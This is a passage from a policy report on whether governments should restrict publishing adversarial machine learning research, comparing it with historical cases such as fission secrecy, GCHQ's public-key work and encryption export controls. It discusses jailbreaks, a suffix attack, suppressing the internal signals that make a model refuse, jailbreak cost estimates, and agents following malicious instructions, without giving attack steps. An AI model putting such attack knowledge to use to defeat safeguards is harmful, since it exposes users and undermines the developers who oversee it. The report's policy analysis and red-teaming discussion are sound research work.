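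CAST did not change its position after the apology. In April a former senior reviewer told The Wire China that many Chinese colleagues had decided not to submit, because they feared taking part would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. Another researcher was still undecided. CAST and other national bodies had also begun asking the organisers of Chinese conferences how to make those events more competitive.

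Some Chinese scientists remained involved in NeurIPS. Yisen Wang of Peking University is one of its tutorial chairs, and Tie-Yan Liu, who heads a research academy in Beijing, is an invited speaker for December. Liu is the first person invited to speak at the main venue while working at a university or research institute in mainland China, according to *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！* (2026), an article on the Chinese site NetEase. It is unclear how many others stayed away. Researchers in China presented more papers at the conference in 2025 than those in the United States, so even a partial boycott could have been noticeable.

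The original policy would not have denied China any knowledge. Researchers at Huawei could still have read every paper, and everyone else would have lost a convenient way to see Huawei's. But the episode shows that a legal restriction can affect many more people than it covers, because cautious organisations may apply it too broadly.

### Funding conditions

The government has more influence over research it pays for. An agency could offer grants for work on attacks only to universities that let it review the papers before publication. A university that agreed would probably lose the fundamental research exclusion for that project, because it would have accepted a restriction on publishing. The jailbreak team, which took no federal money, could ignore the condition.

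The courts have also limited such conditions. In 1991 a federal court sided with Stanford University, which had refused a contract term letting health officials block publication of preliminary findings. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government cannot use grants to control what recipients say outside the programme it is funding. These decisions do not rule out secrecy terms in defence contracts, but they make it legally risky to restrict what a whole university publishes.

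Recent funding rules are mostly about whom researchers work with. The National Science Foundation restricts funding for people and institutions in certain foreign talent-recruitment programmes. Since 2025 the legal definition of a "Chinese military company" has included organisations that have research partnerships with Chinese institutions, according to AAU, an association of American research universities. The Pentagon can't contract with companies listed under that definition.

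The proposals in Congress follow the same approach. The Protecting American Research and Talent Act, introduced in September 2025, would deny universities federal money for fundamental research with Chinese universities that support national defence. Mayer Brown listed it as legislation to watch in March 2026, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027. Another proposal would have made universities track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they left and report any later work for foreign entities of concern. Congress left it out of the 2026 defence bill.

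Neither proposal would stop the jailbreak team from publishing. The first could affect work such as the suffix attack that Harbin Institute of Technology developed with Tencent and the University of California, Davis, if federal money paid for the American part, but the Harbin researchers would still know how the attack worked.

The executive branch is not openly asking for a ban on AI papers either. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, calls for protecting sensitive research from theft without unduly slowing innovation or infringing Americans' rights. It also advises against competing in ways that a capable adversary can counter with less effort. A ban on publishing general attack methods could easily fit that description, because Chinese researchers need little computing power to develop their own.

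### Could Congress simply forbid publication?

Congress could pass a law aimed at attack papers, but it would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects speech and the press. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, a government order that stops someone from publishing. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War.

The closest thing to a precedent for a ban is a 1979 case in which a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government had a statute that specifically covered nuclear secrets and could point to an exceptionally grave danger. It dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on the order.

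The government would have a much weaker case for blocking publication of a commercial chatbot jailbreak than of information about building a hydrogen bomb. It would probably have to prove that publication would cause serious and immediate harm, which is difficult when similar jailbreaks are already public. It might do better with a narrow law against publishing working instructions for disabling a particular weapon system. Punishing authors after publication would not require an order blocking publication in advance, but it would raise many of the same constitutional problems.

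### How much would escape?

Even if the courts allowed a complete ban, at least 82% of the field's articles would be unaffected. Foreign co-authors might also publish joint papers without their American colleagues, which would raise the figure.

Allied governments acting together could cover more of the research than one government could alone. The table below shows the sum of ETO's figures for each group of countries, minus 30% of the articles the allies add, which are assumed to be joint papers already counted. The true overlap could be higher or lower.

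| Countries taking part | All articles: sum | All articles: adjusted | Most-cited tenth: sum | Most-cited tenth: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 18% | 26% | 26% |
| Plus United Kingdom, Australia and Canada | 28% | 25% | 41% | 37% |
| Plus Germany, South Korea, Japan and Singapore | 38% | 32% | up to 56% | up to 47% |

The last two figures are upper limits because Japan has too few of the most-cited articles to appear in the published ranking. If the assumed overlap were 20% or 50%, the largest group's share of all articles would be 34% or 28%, respectively. Even an unusually broad agreement among eight countries would therefore leave roughly two-thirds of the literature outside it.

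Joint papers with Chinese authors reduce the coverage further. The United States can stop the American members of a team from publishing, but their Chinese co-authors would still know the result. If 24% of the most-cited American articles had Chinese co-authors, as CSET found for AI as a whole in 2019, the share that the United States could keep from China would fall from 26% to about 19%.

Counts of researchers show a similar pattern to counts of papers. China employed 41% of the world's leading AI researchers in 2025 and the United States 34%, according to a study by the think tank Carnegie China, described in The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). In 2022 the United States had 46% and China 27%. These figures cover all of AI, not just adversarial machine learning, but they suggest that American law reaches a smaller share of the world's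 expertise than it did in 2022.

These percentages don't measure how many important findings a ban would cover. A single paper, such as the American one on the suffix attack, can matter more than hundreds that extend it. Few papers describe faults in closed military systems in detail, so a country's share of papers is almost no guide to how many of those faults it could keep secret.

### Companies can withhold without a law

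AI companies already keep much of their research private. Only 0.3% of the nearly 8,000 papers at NeurIPS 2026, or about 24, had an author from OpenAI or Anthropic, according to *AI顶会正在悄然改变* (2026), a summary of a *Nature* report published by the Chinese science newspaper 中国科学报. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said that leading laboratories no longer disclose their most important results, partly because of commercial competition. The two companies are somewhat less secretive than the conference figure suggests, since both also publish papers and blog posts on their own websites.

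A company can use confidentiality agreements to stop its employees from revealing a fault in its own model, without any export rule or exception to the First Amendment. Few papers are involved, but the restriction still matters because the company may be the only one that knows about the fault. It can't silence the jailbreak team in the same way, and that team could find a weakness through an ordinary paid account. The company could close the account, but the team would probably already have its result.

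Limiting access to the model would make such discoveries harder, because outsiders can't send test prompts to a model they can't use, whether they work in Beijing or at an American university. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor, reports that in June 2026, after pressure from the Trump administration, OpenAI confirmed it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations vetted by the federal government. That protection weakens once the company opens the models to ordinary customers.

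## What happened when one country restricted similar knowledge alone?

Secrecy worked best in nuclear physics in 1940, when American scientists stopped publishing on fission just as the subject became useful for weapons. Even then, historians disagree about how much it hindered Germany, and the sudden lack of papers helped alert a Soviet physicist to the American bomb project. Later restrictions on encryption and hacking tools did less to delay rivals and often hurt the countries that imposed them. China's rules on software flaws have probably given it some brief but useful head starts.

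### Keeping fission out of the journals

In December 1938, German chemists discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. The nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wanted to keep further results from Germany. In spring 1939, he and his friends proposed that physicists outside the dictatorships keep submitting papers to journals but delay their publication.

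The plan nearly succeeded. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists and a rival American team agreed to it, but it failed because Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. The group doubted that everyone would comply, and feared losing credit and funding to those who didn't. A mistaken news release had also led them to think that the main result was already public in America. In April 1939 they published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon wrote to their governments about uranium.

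Conditions for secrecy were much better a year later. The war had already stopped fission researchers in Britain, France and Germany from publishing, so the United States was the main country still doing so. Szilard held back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. In late May 1940, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. That element was plutonium, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb. In June, two Berkeley physicists who hadn't noticed the connection with fission published the first step of the process.

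Their paper drew protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government order. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, also traces the censorship to Breit's proposal.

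### Did a missing measurement mislead Germany?

The most important withheld result may have been a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In April 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson at Columbia University measured carbon's absorption at 3.0 millibarns (a millibarn is a unit for how readily a nucleus captures a neutron). Fermi thought keeping the figure secret was absurd, but he did so because the university's senior physicist asked him to.

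In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made the same kind of measurement in Heidelberg, on the purest graphite Germany produced in quantity. They measured 9.2 millibarns for the graphite and estimated 7.5 for the carbon alone. A colleague had calculated that a chain reaction was impossible above 7.8. Germany chose heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Weart therefore argues that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

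Later historians have weakened this argument considerably. Walker, in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, points out that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found boron and cadmium, which absorb neutrons strongly, in Bothe's graphite. Hanle told Army Ordnance, which ran the project. It took his finding into account but judged that purer graphite would cost too much.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, rechecked the measurements themselves. Both sides calculated absorption from how far neutrons spread through the graphite:

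σ_a = 1 / (3N²σ_sL²)

Here σ_a is the absorption, N the number of atoms in a given volume, L the distance the neutrons typically spread, and σ_s a measure of how often carbon deflects a neutron without absorbing it. The Americans and Germans both took σ_s to be about 4 barns, but the modern value is 4.93. Since σ_s is in the denominator, both overestimated the absorption by about a fifth. The last column below gives each graphite's impurities as the amount of boron that would have the same effect.

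| Graphite | Wartime figure (millibarns) | Corrected figure | Impurities (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, Germany | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| AGX, United States | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer, United States | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT, United States | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

Pure carbon has a neutron absorption cross-section of about 3.2 millibarns. Fermi's figure of 3.0 was nearly right, but probably by accident, because Americans repeated the measurement in 1942 and got 4.9.

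The table suggests that Germany's main problem was its raw material. The Americans succeeded with unusually pure petroleum coke from one Pennsylvania oil company, which they baked at higher temperatures to remove impurities other than boron. Germany had imported American petroleum coke until January 1940, three months before Fermi's measurement, and afterwards had to use worse feedstocks. Heating did not remove the boron in these, and nobody invented a method that did until 1947. Park and colleagues conclude that giving up graphite was rational for Germany, which was short of coke even for its steelworks.

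The Germans would still have learned something from publication. Werner Heisenberg had predicted in 1939 that carbon's neutron absorption cross-section would be about 3 millibarns, and an American measurement that agreed with him would have given Bothe a strong reason to suspect his sample. Hanle found the boron in April 1941, so secrecy probably delayed the Germans by about a year on this point. With publication, Germany might have used that year to look for better graphite, but it is hard to see where it would have found any.

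Withholding other ideas gave a shorter lead. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a colleague of Heisenberg's, realised by July 1940, about two months after Turner, that a reactor could produce a new nuclear explosive. Groups in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States independently found a basic formula of reactor theory at least six times, according to *Secrecy, simultaneous discovery, and the theory of nuclear reactors*, a later article by Weart. But most of the groups ignored the formula once they had it, and only Fermi's team and the French combined it with experiments.

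Secrecy did the Americans little harm, since the government was soon funding the work and Breit had promised authors that their papers would eventually be published with the original dates. It may have hurt their allies more, because British physicists also thought carbon was an unlikely moderator, and Weart believes the Columbia result could have changed their minds. Germany's own secrecy also did some harm. Army Ordnance gave reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned directly of Hanle's finding about his graphite.

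### The silence that alerted a Soviet physicist

In 1940, the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium sometimes splits by itself. Later, while serving in the air force, he looked through foreign journals for new work on uranium and found that the articles had stopped. He concluded, correctly, that the research had become a secret weapons project. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to leading scientists and officials, and in April 1942 to Stalin. That September, Stalin approved resuming uranium research.

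It is less clear that Flyorov's letters caused the decision. Sergei Kaftanov, the official responsible for science in the wartime government, later recalled them as an essential factor, according to the biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*. But the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is uncertain whether Stalin saw the letter addressed to him. According to a 1995 New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, Soviet spies had also obtained a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. The Soviet government would quite possibly have acted without Flyorov.

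Still, the disappearance of the papers suggested to him that other governments thought it worth building a weapon. The published papers had shown only that a chain reaction might be possible. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had already relied on recent, mostly foreign papers to propose military work on uranium, but expert reviewers rejected the idea as impractical (Shukhovitsky, *Conclusion on Proposal of Maslov and Spinel*).

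The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. That gap is a poor measure of what secrecy can achieve, because spies had supplied a detailed description of the American design. The hydrogen bomb is a better test, because Holloway found one early leak, which was misleading, and no sign of useful leaks after it. The Soviet Union tested a design similar to the American one in 1955, three years after the first American test. It spent some of that time producing rare materials, so the delay in understanding the design was presumably shorter.

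Many of the scientists who built the American bomb had expected something like this. After the war they argued that there was "no secret to be kept", because Soviet physicists were just as able to discover the facts of nature. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, they thought secrecy would at best slow a rival slightly and would have serious drawbacks.

### A secret invention in cryptography

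Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages generally had to share a secret key first. Public-key cryptography removes this requirement. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's published key, but only the recipient has the private key that decrypts it.

The best-known version, RSA, relies on how hard it is to split a large number into its prime factors. Suppose the recipient chooses the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with the number 3. To send the message 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the power of 7, a private number calculated from the two primes, and divides by 33 again, which leaves the original message, 4. Anyone can factor 33, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product of two primes of several hundred digits each on today's computers.

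Three employees of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, worked out the main ideas before anyone published them. The dates of their internal reports come from a history on the website of the publisher O'Reilly.

| Idea | Secret British report | Open publication | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| A variant of RSA | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
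| Agreeing on a key in public | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |

GCHQ revealed this only in December 1997. Whitfield Diffie, one of the American inventors, accepted that the discoveries were parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

GCHQ seems to have gained little from its lead. Schneier notes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ's mathematicians did not see their method as a way to manage keys and did not think of digital signatures. Both are now among the main uses of public-key cryptography, and it took people thinking about business and private messages to find them. Those people were the most likely to see the idea's value, but GCHQ's secrecy had kept it from them.

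The gaps of two to six years are long for work that needs only pencil and paper. One reason is that very few people outside government studied cryptography in the early 1970s. The dates show only when academics published, and a foreign intelligence agency could have found the same methods earlier and kept them secret.

### American limits on exporting encryption

By the 1990s strong encryption was common knowledge, and the United States tried to slow the spread of products that used it. Until 1996 the government treated encryption software with keys longer than 40 bits as a munition, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. It then allowed exports of software with keys of up to 56 bits if the manufacturer promised to develop products with a way to recover the keys.

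These limits kept the encryption in exported products weak. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In 1998, campaigners against the policy spent less than $250,000 to build a machine that found a 56-bit key in under three days. The same machine could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

Foreign companies sold stronger encryption than American companies could export. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 from 29 countries eighteen months earlier. At least 167 used strong encryption, and Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products comparable to American ones on average. They also cite Brokat, a German firm that offered banks stronger encryption than exported American browsers provided.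 Within four years, Brokat had half of the European market for internet banking software.

Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that campaigned against the controls, helped pay for this survey. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, nevertheless take it as proof that the controls did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption abroad and put American companies at a disadvantage. There is good evidence that American companies were disadvantaged, but a count of products can't show that the controls had no effect on availability, because nobody knows how many products there would have been without them.

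Many people abroad used the weak encryption that came with their American browser, even though strong encryption was available. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, summarised by Hoffman and colleagues, found that American software still dominated the world market and that some foreign products were less secure than their labels claimed. The controls may well have helped American intelligence read ordinary foreign traffic for several years, although any government or company that wanted strong encryption could get it.

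The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, but the Bureau of Export Administration still reviewed sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and military organisations, according to its *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). Some of the damage lasted until at least 2015, when researchers discovered that attackers could force many websites and browsers to fall back on the weak keys designed for export in the 1990s. This exposed American users as well as foreign ones.

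The controls also never covered the underlying knowledge. Academics everywhere could read how the strong methods worked, and a printed book of source code was legal to export even when the same code on a disk was not. In 1997 volunteers in Norway scanned such books to rebuild the encryption program PGP.

### The Wassenaar rules on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civil and military uses. In December 2013, when it had 41 members, it added controls aimed at companies selling spyware to repressive governments. China and Israel were not members, so the coalition was large but left out some important producers.

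The new rules defined intrusion software as software designed to evade detection or defeat protections on a device in order to extract data or run outside commands. They covered products for creating, delivering or controlling intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Published information was exempt.

The United States issued a draft of its own version in May 2015. It would have required a licence to send the covered items anywhere except Canada, and the Commerce Department planned to refuse most applications for tools that exploited unknown flaws. Security researchers objected that they fix flaws using the same knowledge attackers use to exploit them. A researcher who found a flaw might need a licence to explain it to a foreign company or to a colleague in another country. Google said it could need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands.

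The department received more than 260 comments and withdrew the draft within months. Uncertainty about what the rules meant caused some harm. In 2015, for example, HP pulled out of a hacking contest in Japan that paid researchers for flaws and passed the flaws to manufacturers, because the legal position was too complicated.

In December 2017 the Wassenaar members agreed to exempt technology shared to disclose flaws or respond to attacks. The American rule took effect in March 2022. It allows most exports without a licence but still restricts many of those going to government users in countries such as China.

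There is little sign that the controls delayed any government that wanted to learn how to break into devices. Free attack tools were already on the internet, and Israeli firms remained major suppliers of spyware. The controls have had more effect on companies, because a government can identify and punish a seller much more easily than it can stop researchers from learning a technique. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the spyware maker FinFisher with selling surveillance software to Turkey without a licence.

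### China's limits on its own security researchers

Until 2017, Chinese teams dominated Pwn2Own, a contest in Canada where researchers win money for breaking into widely used software and the organisers report the flaws to the manufacturers. The Chinese teams stayed away in 2018, and the organisers and several news outlets attributed this to a government ban. China opened its own contest, the Tianfu Cup, that November.

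The immediate effect on Pwn2Own was large. Its total prizes fell from $833,000 in 2017 to $267,000 in 2018. They recovered to $545,000 in 2019 without the Chinese teams, although these totals also depend on which products and prizes the organisers offer. Other researchers could replace some of the lost work, but they might not find the same flaws.

A government can gain from even a short lead in knowing about a flaw. At the first Tianfu Cup, a researcher from the security company Qihoo 360 won the top prize for breaking into an iPhone, and Apple fixed the flaw about two months later. Patrick Howell O'Neill reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2021 that Chinese intelligence had used the attack in the meantime to spy on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Two months was enough because the targets were already carrying vulnerable phones.

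Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies that supply network products in China to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. Researchers generally can't publish the details before a repair is available, and can't share unpublished details with anyone abroad except the product's supplier. Manufacturers can therefore still learn of a flaw and fix it, but the state may know about it before it is fixed. If a repair took 81 days, the average that Atefi and colleagues found for Chromium's public releases, the ministry could know about the flaw for more than 11 weeks before the repair was released.

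Microsoft said in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, and that the rule was a likely reason. The timing fits, but hackers could have found or bought more flaws for other reasons. The rule also made Chinese companies more cautious about reporting flaws abroad. In late 2021 an Alibaba Cloud engineer told the foundation that maintains Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, about a very serious flaw in it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. Penalties like this could delay repairs to software that Chinese companies use.

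### How adversarial machine learning compares

The table compares the cases with research on general attack methods, such as jailbreaks that work on many models.

| Case | Producers outside the restriction | Cost of experiments | Open literature | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1940 | Few, and mostly silent | High | About 18 months old | Months to a year |
| Public-key methods, 1970s | Few | Very low | Very small | 2–6 years |
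| Encryption exports, 1990s | Many | Low | Large | Small for determined users |
| Intrusion software, from 2013 | Many | Low | Large | No clear delay |
| Chinese flaw rules, from 2018 | Many | Usually low | Large | Weeks or months per flaw |
| General attacks on AI | Many | Low | Large | Probably under a year for most |

General attack methods are most like encryption in the 1990s, which also had many producers, cheap experiments and a large open literature. But the American encryption controls at least helped keep weak products in use abroad, because American browsers were popular there. Withholding attack papers would not have that advantage, because Chinese researchers can study the open-weight models they already have.

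Fission was much easier to keep secret than research on adversarial attacks. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and by the time the Americans stopped publishing, most of the others had stopped too. A similar ban on attack research would miss roughly two-thirds of the literature even if eight countries joined it. The German project also lacked pure graphite, whereas a Chinese group working on attacks needs no comparably scarce material.

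A new kind of attack might be more like public-key cryptography in 1970, when hardly anyone was looking for it. Far more people could look now, with help from AI agents, so a lead of several years seems unlikely unless the idea is very unusual. GCHQ's experience also suggests that a country withholding such an idea could miss its best uses.

Chinese researchers could make a discovery like Flyorov's. If American papers on one type of attack suddenly stopped, that would give them good reason to investigate it. They would learn less from silence at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because it is already normal.

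The Wassenaar dispute also resembles adversarial machine learning because defenders in both fields need working attacks to test their systems. But the 2017 exemption would be harder to apply to AI. A software maker can usually repair a flaw after a private warning, whereas a general jailbreak can affect dozens of developers, and nobody can recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

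China's flaw rules are the best comparison for keeping a fault in one particular AI system secret. In both cases the secret is a specific flaw that stays useful until the owner fixes it. A fault in a closed military system could stay secret much longer, because outsiders can't buy the system and test it as they can an iPhone.

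## What could a restriction still deny China, and what would it cost?

A restriction could keep China from learning about faults in systems that Chinese researchers can't examine, such as an American military classifier or an unreleased language model. This is the strongest case for withholding research, but it applies to only a small part of the field. Extending secrecy to general attack methods would deny China much less and do more harm, because Western defenders also learn from papers on those methods.

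### Findings that only one side can make

Anyone with an open-weight model can look for a general attack method, but other findings require access to something that only one side holds.

| Finding | What the rival lacks | What could end the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness of a military system | The system and its private training images | Repair, capture or theft |
| Inner workings of an unreleased model | The model's inner values | Theft, or a similar Chinese model |
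| Safeguard settings | The rules that decide what a service blocks | Repeated testing, or a change of settings |
| Result that needs frontier-scale computing | Enough advanced chips | Chinese developers catching up |

A restriction would probably preserve the longest lead on weaknesses in military systems, because in peacetime a rival gets almost no feedback on whether a trick would fool a system it has never handled. It could get that feedback in a war, when it might capture the equipment or see which of its vehicles were hit.

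The case for restricting publication is weaker when the research concerns the inner workings of an unreleased model. A company's researchers might discover which internal signals make their model refuse a request, and how to suppress them. A rival can't use that finding directly without the model's weights. The company therefore needs to protect the weights more than the paper, although the paper would become much more dangerous if someone stole the weights.

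A rival can use safeguard settings as soon as it learns them, but it can also discover a lot by testing. In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack the testers ran, and no universal jailbreak was found for either below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Keeping settings private may help to stop amateurs, but a government could easily spend far more than $14,000.

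Some results require a model as large as the best American ones, so an American lead in them lasts until China has a comparable model. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Remler (2026) estimates that Chinese systems have been roughly three to 12 months behind the American frontier over the past two years. American controls on chip exports have helped to preserve the gap, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The chip controls account for most of the delay in China obtaining such results, and withholding the papers adds to it.

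Governments and companies already keep many of these findings private, so a new restriction would withhold from China only what they currently reveal, such as detailed test reports that contractors or companies would otherwise publish.

### How safety research could help a rival

Safety research can help a rival even when it contains no attack. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four risks of working with a rival:

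- The work could make AI more capable everywhere.
- It could improve the rival's AI more than one's own.
- It could expose sensitive information about other technologies.
- It could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

The first three risks apply to publishing as well as to joint projects. The fourth mostly requires contact, since downloading a paper doesn't give a reader in Beijing a way to put a backdoor in an American laboratory's software. Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of research against these risks.

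| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Larger gain for the rival | Sensitive information | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims about AI systems | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared rules and good practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared computers and software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
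| Testing models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

No rating is higher than moderate. Testing carries some risk because the techniques that best reveal what a model can do may also improve it. For instance, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. Tests of hacking or weapons knowledge can also reveal what the testers know about those subjects.

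Bucknall and colleagues did not assess robustness as a separate area. They mention it when discussing software that monitors AI systems, noting that models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks. They think cooperating on tests of such monitors would not carry the same risks as testing the models directly. Their judgement is brief and tentative, but it suggests they saw little danger in at least one kind of defensive work.

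Their first risk partly supports withholding defences. They note that safety advances could make a system more suitable for deployment, which fits RAND's concern that China could put more robust AI into military systems sooner. But no one has a reliable defence for image classifiers yet, so there is little of this kind to withhold.

Withholding chatbot defences would also put Western users at risk. The three most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform popular with start-ups, were all Chinese in early 2026, according to Remler. If Chinese developers lack good defences, criminals can misuse their models against people anywhere, and products that American companies build on those models will have the same weaknesses.

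### Secret tests of Chinese systems

Remler proposes that the Department of Energy set up a classified programme at its national laboratories to attack and test advanced Chinese models. The testers would study how well the models could plan military operations, break into computers without human help or assist in designing biological weapons. They would avoid commercial cloud services, which could record their queries. They would also produce summaries and risk ratings that the government could declassify.

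Remler argues for secrecy on the grounds that nobody could run such tests responsibly in the open. Secrecy could also keep Chinese developers from repairing their models, though Remler does not state this as an aim. If the testers found inputs that reliably made a Chinese military planning model fail, classifying the report would preserve the weakness for American use, since a public report would let the developer correct it.

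Flaws sometimes remain unfixed after they are published. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, FAR.AI, May 2026) found that a published attack on an earlier DeepSeek model still worked on its successor. A military would have stronger reasons than a chatbot company to fix a known weakness, so secrecy could still matter for weapons.

The same fault may affect American users, however. Remler also wants the Commerce Department to publish risk assessments within 72 hours of a major Chinese release, and the government's cybersecurity agency to warn American organisations about specific weaknesses. In an evaluation it has already published, the Commerce Department found that agents built on DeepSeek models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on American models. The Chinese developer can learn what to fix from every such warning. An agency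 that found a serious fault in a Chinese model would therefore have to choose between protecting American users and keeping the fault secret for its own use, unless only the Chinese military used the model.

### What defenders would lose

Secrecy reduces the number of people who can test a defence. Suppose 20 independent groups each have a 10% chance of finding a particular weakness in a year. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If only three groups are allowed to see the research and test the defence, the chance falls to 27%. Groups that use the same methods would add less than this calculation assumes, but the three permitted groups are also likely to think alike.

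FAR.AI's tests show what outsiders can contribute. It estimated that the cost of an attack differed more than a hundredfold between models. A company testing only its own product could not easily have made that comparison. Alongside the results, FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards, based on defences from other developers, which a company with a weak model could use to see what its competitors do better.

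Repairs would also take longer, because a researcher can't privately warn every hospital, bank or small developer that has adapted an open-weight model. Warning thousands of organisations in confidence is not very different from publishing. A restriction would do much less harm if the flaw were in one military system, because its owner and contractor can fix it without telling anyone else.

Restrictions could also drive researchers away. Academics need publications to get jobs, so if they couldn't publish on attacks, some would choose another subject and others might leave the country. Since 2018 more Chinese students and scholars have returned from the United States than have gone there, reversing a pattern of four decades, according to the Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*. The institute, a Washington think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy,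 links this to visa restrictions, investigations of Chinese scientists and talk of espionage. Better opportunities in China could also explain some of it.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because of the models' hacking abilities. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, reports that the ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls after about three weeks. A lasting ban of this kind would exclude many of the people best able to find a model's faults.

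### Joint research is already shrinking

Joint research by American and Chinese scientists across 74 technologies has declined since its peak in 2019, according to ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*. American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016, but in slightly more than a quarter by the time of the study in November 2025. The United States was still China's largest research partner.

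ASPI also measured how closely the two countries collaborate for their size:

I = C / √(R₁ · R₂)

C is the volume of their joint research, and R₁ and R₂ are the two countries' total research outputs. If each country produces 100 papers and the joint volume is 10, the intensity is 10%. If China's output then rises to 400 and nothing else changes, the intensity falls to 5%. By this measure, collaboration was falling back towards its 2005 level. Some of that decline only reflects China's growth, but the volume of joint research has also fallen since 2019.

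The Quincy Institute reports that joint papers across all of science peaked earlier, falling from about 55,000 in 2017 to about 45,000 in 2022. American collaboration with the European Union grew by 21% between 2017 and 2024, so American researchers were not withdrawing from foreign partnerships in general. Joint papers on advanced uses of neural networks fell by 54% over a decade, while those on liver disease rose by 56%.

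Joint research overall fell in 2021, but ETO found no sign of a fall in AI. Joint AI research may have started to decline after 2021, or some AI topics may have declined while others grew.

The share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell from more than 35% in 2000 to less than 18% in 2023, yet China overtook the United States in contributions to the most-cited 1% of papers. The Quincy Institute argues that China can still read American publications, while American scientists have lost collaborations that gave them an early view of Chinese work. That early view is becoming more valuable. According to The Strategist, China recently took the lead from the United States in high-impact papers on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language.

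### How China could respond

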